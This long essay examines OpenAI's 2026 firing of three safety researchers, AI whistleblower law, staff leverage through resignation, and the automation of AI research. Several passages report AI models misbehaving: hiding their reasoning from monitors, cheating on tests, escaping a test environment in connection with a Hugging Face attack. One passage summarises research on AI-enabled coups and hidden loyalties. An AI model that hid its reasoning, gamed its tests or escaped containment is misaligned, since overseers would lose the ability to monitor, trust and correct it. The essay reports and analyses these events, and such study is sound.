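A company that cannot stop staff from leaving or speaking out can still fire them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they called a pretext.

The dispute grew out of an argument about how well people can monitor AI systems. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers can read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that labs should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Wang co-authored it.

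In the summer of 2026, staff at several labs discussed new designs that would write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel and later helped write a similar proposal. He says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

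Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. OpenAI let the investigators work from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves.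 A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers say they never shared confidential material outside the company. They say they received no written explanation and that each heard a different reason.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
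|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Efforts to get labs to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

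The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models and allow open discussion. Korbak wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor AI agents (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

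OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and preferred to keep employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself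 the problem.

### Discipline or retaliation?

OpenAI's dismissal of the three employees was at least partly retaliation if the company would have let an uncritical employee off with a warning for handling information in the same way. This is true even if the three did break a rule. If OpenAI would have fired anyone who did the same, the dismissals were ordinary discipline.

Several facts support the researchers. They were among OpenAI's most prominent internal safety advocates, and the company has not said what information they mishandled. OpenAI had also approved at least some of the contacts it later held against them. It chose Korbak to work with METR and, by Balesni's account, authorised him to talk to Greenblatt.

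OpenAI's account is plausible too. The company had a real leak to investigate, and it concerned the design of its best model, which competitors would want to know. Anthropic protects the same kind of secret: when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees not to discuss model designs with them. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of open criticism. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak himself had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The employees who funded the political opponents of OpenAI's president had kept their jobs.

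OpenAI's silence about the details does not help to decide between the accounts. An employer with a weak case would avoid specifics, but so would one with a strong case that wanted to respect privacy or avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations does not help either, because, as thezvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. Comparable cases would be better evidence. If other employees exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain what these three did that was worse.

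OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security. He says the company told him he would have been warned rather than fired if he hadn't sent it (thezvi, *OpenAI #8*). If that is accurate, it meets the test for retaliation almost exactly, but it is his own account of a private conversation.

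In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, which is a warning to remaining staff.

Politicians took sides before much was known. On the day of the first report, Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.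 They requested answers by 13 November. By the end of October, neither side had published evidence that settled the matter.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but this had not happened by then. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

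### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to check because people who are afraid to speak will rarely confirm it under their own names.

Even a small risk of dismissal can be a strong deterrent at a lab that pays mainly in shares. Suppose an employee has $3 million of unvested equity and thinks speaking up carries a 0.5% chance of dismissal. The expected loss from speaking up is $15,000. If three dismissals raise that estimate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $150,000, even though the company's written policies have not changed.

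Vague rules deter dissent more than clear ones, because employees who have to guess what is forbidden may find it safer not to criticise the company at all. The fired researchers therefore asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules are particularly important for outside assessors, who depend on employees to tell them where to look.

Despite the dismissals, more than two dozen people told Axios in November about internal arguments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dismissal can also backfire, since people who have lost their jobs have less reason to keep quiet. The three researchers' letter received worldwide coverage and gave members of Congress a reason to question OpenAI. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, the researchers might have lost their vested shares for publishing it.

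### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for people who report AI risks. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public, but it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

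Employees must take their report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee can show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them even without the report. The test for retaliation above depends on the same question, and the law places most of the burden of proof on the employer.

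The October dismissals show how narrow this protection is. The law might protect Korbak's and Balesni's warnings to managers if a court accepted that less monitorable models posed a catastrophic risk. It would not protect their messages to Greenblatt, because a researcher at an outside nonprofit is not one of its permitted recipients.

No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether any law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw OpenAI's escape from a test environment and warned the government. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees did warn executives months before the Hugging Face attack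 that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

British law is broader in that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if their employer has broken no law. The Act sets much stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than for reports to an employer or regulator.

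The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in American whistleblower protection. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone broke the law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

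| What an employee does | Protection under SB 53 | Protection under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a regulator of a catastrophic danger | Yes, if their work covers such risks | Yes |
| Warns a regulator of a smaller but substantial danger that is lawful | No | Yes |
| Gives the same warning to a journalist or an outside nonprofit | No | No |
| Objects to a lawful contract or product that poses no such danger | No | No |
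| Resigns in protest and loses unvested shares | No | No |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Senate Judiciary Committee.

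Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House has yet to vote on it, and the final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower rules survive.

Even if Congress passed the whistleblower bill, it would not cover many of the decisions that staff have fought over. Advertising in ChatGPT was legal, and so was Brockman's donation to a super PAC. Google's Pentagon contract expressly limits the military to lawful uses. An employee might think each of these was a terrible mistake without being able to point to a violation or a specific danger to the public. American labour law protects some joint action by employees, but whistleblower law does not protect an employee whose only complaint is that executives made a bad decision.

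Whistleblower laws also do little for people who resign. They compensate employees whom a company has punished, and someone who leaves voluntarily generally doesn't qualify unless they can show that the employer made it intolerable to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares were due to vest, and he had to bear the whole loss himself. He might have had a claim if he had reported a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general and lost his job for it.

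## Why departures can lose their force

Contracts and dismissals can weaken a threat to leave. Even without them, executives may be able to ignore the threat if they expect to fill the empty posts easily, if the staff most likely to leave have already gone, or if AI systems do so much of the research that there are few people whose refusal to work would matter.

### Replacement

The argument that leaving is futile because labs can replace people has three premises:

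1. The lab can soon fill the post with someone about as good.
2. The newcomer will do the work that the leaver objected to.
3. A leaver who joins a rival speeds up AI development there instead.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, applied this argument to alignment jobs. He was writing on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. In his view, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of brilliant applicants, so anyone who gives up a job there makes room for someone equally skilled who cares less about catastrophe. The replacement would work on whatever gets the current model released and neglect methods that might control far more capable ones. The lab would lose nothing, and its safety research would get worse.

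A commenter, RationalElf, doubted that equally good people were available. In the commenter's experience, labs sometimes leave alignment jobs unfilled because they can't find strong candidates, or hire noticeably weaker people. This impression comes from acquaintances, but it fits with how much labs pay for experienced researchers. RationalElf also pointed out that if an equally good person would take the job, the first candidate is free to work somewhere with a greater shortage of talent, such as METR.

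Halberstadt concedes in a footnote that his reasoning also seems to justify building the most advanced models, since someone else would build them if he didn't. He has no clear answer to this, except that he thinks such work is obviously bad while alignment research is a borderline case. How easily someone can be replaced affects what their departure would achieve, but it can't settle whether they should stay, because people also disagree about whether the work itself is harmful.

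A researcher has less leverage if the lab can replace them, even with someone less productive. Suppose a researcher brings a lab $40 million a year more than their pay. Losing them without finding a successor would cost the lab $40 million in a year. If the lab instead finds a successor after three months, and that person contributes $4 million less in their first year, the lab loses $14 million. If the researcher also joins a rival and helps it take $20 million of business from the lab, the loss rises to $34 million. Joining a competitor therefore gives a researcher more leverage over the lab than leaving the industry does, though it may do nothing to slow AI development as a whole.

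Labs may also find it harder to replace people who leave in protest than people who leave for a higher salary, because good applicants may share the objection. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants more people to put pressure on labs, so he has a reason to stress how well pressure works. But Amodei made a similar claim about rivals that lost job candidates to Anthropic.

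A lab can survive heavy turnover. Half of the founding members of Elon Musk's xAI had left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026), yet work on its Grok models continued. The departures may still have slowed the company, and Musk may not have wanted to keep everyone, since he suggested that he had pushed some of them out.

### The exit that created Anthropic

One of the most consequential departures from an AI lab took place in 2020 and 2021, when a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Quartz's *OpenAI staffers who are supposed to make sure AI doesn't go rogue* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei started the company with nine other former OpenAI employees, and attributes the split to disagreements about safety. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. These explanations are compatible, but neither identifies a decision that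 OpenAI could have reversed to keep the founders.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI became more cautious because the group left. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. If the group had stayed, their work might have sped up those releases, or their arguments for delay might have slowed them. Nobody can tell which, but OpenAI did lose several senior people who might have objected to its later decisions.

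Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI a major competitor. Alberto's newsletter essay *The Singularity Paradox* describes an industry in which each new lab was founded to stop an older one from winning, first OpenAI against DeepMind and then Anthropic against OpenAI. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives distrust as perhaps the most important reason companies continue despite their own warnings, since each doubts its rivals' judgement and would rather arrive first. Another serious competitor therefore gave OpenAI more to lose from any delay.

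The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also gave dissatisfied colleagues somewhere to go. Jan Leike moved there in 2024 and continued his research, and in 2026 employees warned OpenAI's managers that Brockman's donations might drive people to Anthropic. The founders' exit years earlier made these later threats more believable. In the leverage model, Anthropic's existence makes OpenAI's staff more likely to leave (a higher q) and more damaging to lose (a higher v), but it also makes some of their demands harder to meet (a higher C).

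Competition between labs gives staff better outside options, but it can also give executives a reason to refuse their demands. Which effect is larger depends on the demand. Brockman could stop giving to a super PAC without helping Anthropic build a better model, so competition mostly strengthened the staff's position in that dispute. A long pause in training could put Anthropic ahead, so when staff demand one, competition strengthens the executives' reasons to refuse much more than it strengthens the staff's position.

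Other former employees have also taken their skills to new or rival labs. Alberto mentions that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded start-ups after leaving OpenAI, and that Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic. Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. But Alberto thinks many others leave the industry for good, and that news reports seldom cover them because moves between famous companies make better stories. If he is right, the public record exaggerates how often departing staff end up at another lab.

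### Selection

A lab can replace everyone who leaves and still end up with a more compliant staff. The selection argument assumes that people who leave over a decision object more strongly than both those who stay and those who replace them, and that nobody who stays changes their mind. If so, each departure makes the next threat to resign less effective.

Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers. If executives refuse a demand, 20 strong objectors each have a 50% chance of leaving, and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. Executives refuse, the expected number leave, and the lab replaces them with people who each have a 5% chance of leaving over the next dispute. Each departure costs $50 million, as in the earlier examples.

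| Dispute | Strong objectors | Other researchers | Expected departures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 80 | 14 | $700m |
| Second | 10 | 90 | 9.5 | $475m |
| Third | 5 | 95 | 7.25 | About $363m |

Executives who care only about these costs would have agreed to a $500 million demand before the first walkout but would refuse it afterwards, even though the lab employs as many researchers as before.

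Selection can weaken collective threats even more. In the earlier example of a staff letter, ten people signed without waiting for anyone else, and 85 more followed. Those ten are probably also among the most likely to resign. If they left and more cautious people replaced them, nobody would sign first, and the letter would get no signatures. Executives might conclude that their staff were content, even though 85 of them would still have signed if others had started.

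The weakest assumption is that the people who stay never change their minds. If ten of the 90 other researchers became strong objectors before the second dispute, the expected loss would return to $700 million. A shocking incident or a broken promise could easily change that many minds. New recruits may also object more than the people they replace, especially at a company that advertises its concern for safety.

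OpenAI's experience after November 2023 is the best evidence for selection. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left by May 2024, including two reportedly fired. Excluding administrative and communications staff, ten people had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for research on controlling very advanced AI. Only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later.

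Some of the employees who left may not have joined the staff revolt over Altman. Quartz examined a copy of the staff letter with 702 signatures and did not find the names of Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe or Karpathy, all of whom later left. They may have signed a later version, and Leike had publicly called on the board to resign. About 68 of the 770 employees were missing from that copy, so six departures in six months do not prove that people who had not signed left unusually fast. Showing that would require comparing their departure rate with that of the signers.

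Yet staff at the labs continued to dissent openly for years after these exits, and employees of several labs signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and six people told the reporters that some employees were urging senior executives to pause development.

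Some of the later objectors, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, joined OpenAI after the exits of 2024. In the week the company fired them, David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and criticised the company's safety culture. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. He objected to OpenAI's carelessness about more ordinary risks, so the company had lost the confidence of someone outside the group that left in 2024.

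The evidence therefore counts against the strongest version of the argument, that a lab eventually runs out of objectors, because new incidents and new employees have produced more of them. Departures may still have reduced dissent, since nobody knows how much more there would have been at OpenAI in 2026 if the earlier leavers had stayed. The company has also grown about fivefold since the staff letter, so the number of objectors could rise while their share of the staff falls. Robinson, Korbak and Balesni have now left too.

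### Whether objectors should leave or stay

If departures remove a lab's objectors, people who want to restrain it might do better to stay. Staff and outside commentators argued about this throughout the autumn of 2026, most prominently in response to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA". Alexander coined SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit regardless of their role or how responsible their employer is.

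Alexander's first choice is a pause that governments and companies agree on. His objection to SURA concerns what happens if they fail to agree. In that case, he wants the companies that take the danger most seriously to be ahead, so they can use their lead to make powerful AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. He calls this fallback Plan C, and resignations could weaken it by removing worried people from those companies.

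In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi accepts that an agreed pause may not happen, that preparing a fallback makes sense, and that the fallback would suffer if every worried employee left. But he thinks a few more resignations would make an agreed pause more likely and might even help the fallback. He also rejects the idea that a harmful job becomes acceptable because somebody else would do it.

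Much of the disagreement is about how well the fallback would work. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of an agreed pause, and that AI development will turn out well 95% of the time with a pause and 70% of the time without one. The chance of a good outcome is then 75%, in line with Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe. Now suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 25%. The resignations do more good than harm only if they lower the chance of a good outcome without a pause by less than about 1.7 percentage points.

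Someone who gives the fallback only a 10% chance of success should be far more willing to leave, because on the same assumptions resignations would help unless they cut that chance by more than half. Alexander thinks a really good version of the fallback would work more than 90% of the time. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. People who disagree this much about alignment will disagree about quitting even if they agree on how resignations affect public opinion.

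In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A group that races ahead because it considers itself the good side fails that test, since its opponents can reason identically. The argument that a departing employee would simply be replaced has the same problem. If every employee stays for that reason, executives never face a threat to leave, even if the whole staff objects. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said that he too favoured mutually beneficial bargains. If governments would not agree, his second choice was for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves.

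Another reason to stay is to be able to warn the public when something goes badly wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* raises three doubts about this plan. Labs will probably share the most important information only with senior researchers, and restrict it further as the stakes rise. An employee is likely to get only one chance to warn the public. And the warning will work only if the danger is clear by then, which it may not be. A junior engineer who stays for this reason could spend years advancing the lab's work without ever seeing evidence of the danger.

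Employees can also stay but refuse to do work they consider harmful. Since firing them would attract publicity, the easiest response for executives is to quietly transfer them to a harmless job. A refusal is also harder for outsiders to verify than a resignation.

### Threatening to leave over one demand

Instead of resigning at once, staff can promise to leave unless the company meets a particular demand. Halberstadt recommends that people publish their red lines before they join a lab, so that friends can hold them to account. He expects a resignation over such a line to have more influence than turning down the job, especially if several employees coordinate.

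A limited demand is also easier for executives to accept. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked an unusually weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which a lab stops making its models more capable, moves the staff who did that work to alignment and products, and resumes if other labs do not follow its example. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is simpler than negotiating common rules with competitors.

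A threat to leave is more likely to work if the staff ask for a pause with a time limit. On the earlier figures, a one-month trial pause would harm Anthropic slightly less than losing all twelve researchers in the first example, so their threat could be just enough to secure one, but not an indefinite pause. A short trial might still fail to influence other labs, but the staff could check whether Anthropic kept to it and decide again at the end of the month whether to leave.

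Employees who set a red line for resigning can struggle to define it. A vague line such as "unsafe training" leaves room to argue about whether the company has crossed it, and a precise line can miss the decision that turns out to matter. Employees must also be willing to leave when their deadline passes, perhaps after another year of getting to know colleagues, earning shares and taking on responsibilities. If they stay, their colleagues' threats to resign also become less believable.

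### When AI systems do the research

Automation could undermine all these strategies. A lab that relies on AI systems for research needs fewer people, so executives have less to fear from those who leave. Staff would lose all their leverage only if the systems did the work that gives researchers their bargaining power, executives trusted the results without many people to check them, and the systems carried out instructions that people might refuse.

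The labs' own figures suggest that AI systems are taking on more of the work. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

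OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures don't measure how many people a lab could do without. Claude may write most of the code while engineers decide what the code should do and whether to accept it. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led its research, and people still supervised the work it counted as led by Claude. OpenAI also judged its AI intern by its own measurements and acknowledged that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's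 agents completed successfully.

An independent test found a similar gap between doing research tasks and producing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The test covered only two papers, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. But the papers' authors could still see that the work was not good enough, and a lab that wants to rely on automated research needs people with that judgement.

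The labs' research vacancies and the sums they pay to keep experienced people also suggest that they still need researchers. This might change quickly. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continued, but added that they might not.

Executives may also be unable to trust AI systems to follow their instructions, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra. This differs from a researcher's moral objection, since nobody can negotiate company policy with a model that cheats on a test. But unreliable systems give a lab more reason to keep the people who can detect and correct their misbehaviour.

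### Fewer people whose cooperation matters

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned of a more extreme consequence of automation, that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators have historically needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and these people could refuse orders, resist or desert. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed only a few leaders would remove that check.

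Today, an executive at an AI lab who wants to pursue a military project that most researchers oppose needs at least some of them to work on it. With enough capable AI systems, a handful of willing people might be able to do the work, and the project could continue even if all the other researchers resigned.

The analogy with a coup is imperfect because executives still answer to boards, investors, customers and the law, which a group staging a coup would be trying to overcome. AI systems also won't inevitably be obedient. The Forethought researchers wanted developers to make systems that refuse to help with a coup, and to check them for hidden loyalties. Labs could likewise build limits into the systems that do their research. But unless someone outside management could enforce those limits, executives could change them, much as Google changed its rule against weapons.

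For a time, automation could instead give more leverage to the people who oversee it. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of which require human judgement. If AI systems finish the other 90 days' work in nine, the project takes 19 days, and human work accounts for more than half of that time. A one-day absence by the person in charge then lengthens the project by about 5%, up from 1% before automation.

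Individual leverage can rise even as the staff's combined leverage falls. A lab that would lose $5 million for each of 200 researchers who left has $1 billion at stake if they all leave. If automation reduces them to ten supervisors, and the lab would lose $60 million for each who left, the total falls to $600 million, but each supervisor has 12 times as much leverage as each researcher had. Ten people can also agree more easily than 200.

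But executives would find ten supervisors easier to buy off. Paying each a $15 million retention bonus, the amount Alex Turner imagined Google offering, would cost $150 million, a quarter of what the lab would lose if all ten left. Executives could also choose supervisors who rarely object, and few other people might know enough about what the systems were doing to raise the alarm. The supervisors' leverage would last only until AI systems could reliably check one another's work. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for automated researchers and they need little oversight, that leverage could end before some of its newest employees' shares have fully vested.

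## Whether staff pressure amounts to accountability

If AI systems take over most of the research, executives will have less to fear from their staff. Whether that would be a loss for the public depends on what staff pressure achieves until then. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to The Hill. But staff can make a decision damaging for executives without holding them accountable for it.

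### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Scholars of government now use this definition widely. It is narrower than the common use of the word to mean little more than good behaviour.

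The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. In many countries an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it.

This definition excludes transparency, participation and control, which can resemble accountability. A company that publishes safety reports is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum examines them. Staff who advise executives before a decision are participating in it, whereas executives are held accountable for what they have already done. People can control someone's conduct through orders or money without ever hearing that person explain it.

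Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An executive who willingly answers hard questions from staff has the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if the executive would have to answer even when unwilling.

### How staff pressure measures up

Executives at AI labs do explain themselves to staff. The Irish Times reports that in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Bovens accepts informal obligations, so such meetings might count as accountability if executives felt obliged to hold them and to answer staff. Google's executives evidently felt no such obligation in April 2026, when they signed the Pentagon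 deal without announcing it to staff.

Staff constantly judge executives in petitions, posts and private chats, but they have no common standard like the statutes a court applies or the accounting rules an auditor applies. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability includes "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". Coxon judged AI labs by the risk of human extinction, while Zoë Hitzig judged OpenAI by what advertising might do to its users. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, became an organiser because of how Israel used the company's technology in Gaza, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). An executive could meet one of these standards and fail the other two.

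A lab's published commitments come closest to a shared standard, because staff can check executives' decisions against the text. But executives write the commitments and can rewrite them, as Google did with its ban on AI for weapons.

Staff are better at imposing consequences, since they can leave, put off recruits and embarrass the company. A court should punish serious misconduct more heavily than trivial misconduct, but the harm staff can do to a company depends mostly on how hard they are to replace. A minor complaint from the people who run a lab's largest training runs may therefore worry executives more than a serious one from people who are easier to replace.

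Executives can also hear a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's reportedly did when two employees warned that the company's tests were poorly monitored. The warning came months before the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign that the executives faced any consequences in between.

Staff also answer to nobody for how they use their leverage. Unlike a parliament that questions a minister, they do not have to face voters, and they have no general duty to put the public's interests before their own. By Bovens's definition, staff pressure is mostly a form of control, though executives may choose to explain their decisions informally.

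### Expertise, early knowledge and commitment

Staff pressure could still be a useful check without meeting the definition of accountability. Kate Andrias, a Columbia University law professor who supports stronger unions, argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that the people who build AI can see its risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. The warnings at OpenAI support her claim that staff see risks earlier. So do the reports from employees who told Axios in November that unreleased models sometimes hid their reasoning, because the public could not test those models.

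Researchers' expertise is a good reason to believe them about whether a monitoring system works, but a weaker reason to defer to them on whether a democracy should use autonomous weapons or how much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines. Those questions also depend on values, and training AI models doesn't give anyone special authority to settle them.

Andrias writes that tech workers often choose their careers partly because they believe technology can benefit society. Many therefore feel betrayed when their employer builds drone-targeting systems or uses their expertise to train their replacements. This commitment can lead them to object when no law requires it, and Coxon and a few others have given up shares because of their objections. But it also makes some reluctant to leave, and staff who believe they work for the safest lab may oppose a delay that outsiders would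 welcome.

### Money and representativeness

Many staff have a conflict of interest that would disqualify a judge, because they own a large stake in the company they would have to restrain. At the end of September 2026, a delay that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would have reduced option holders' $119 billion of paper gains by at least $11.9 billion.

The staff who object in public are also a minority. Wikipedia's *OpenAI and unions* puts OpenAI's workforce at 4,500, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. About 1,300 people signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Even if all of them had worked at those two companies, they would have been about 13% of the combined staff. Many who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter, but nobody knows how many.

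Some of the signatories held senior positions. Besides the executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

The people with leverage don't represent everyone who works for the labs. In 2021 and 2022, 51 data annotators in Nairobi worked on ChatGPT through the contractor Sama. They reviewed violent text and images for less than $2 an hour, and workers later alleged lasting psychological harm. The annotators knew firsthand about one harm the work caused but had almost no power to change it.

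About 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Unlike the labs' researchers, the guards have a union, but they work for staffing agencies and so do not bargain directly with the labs.

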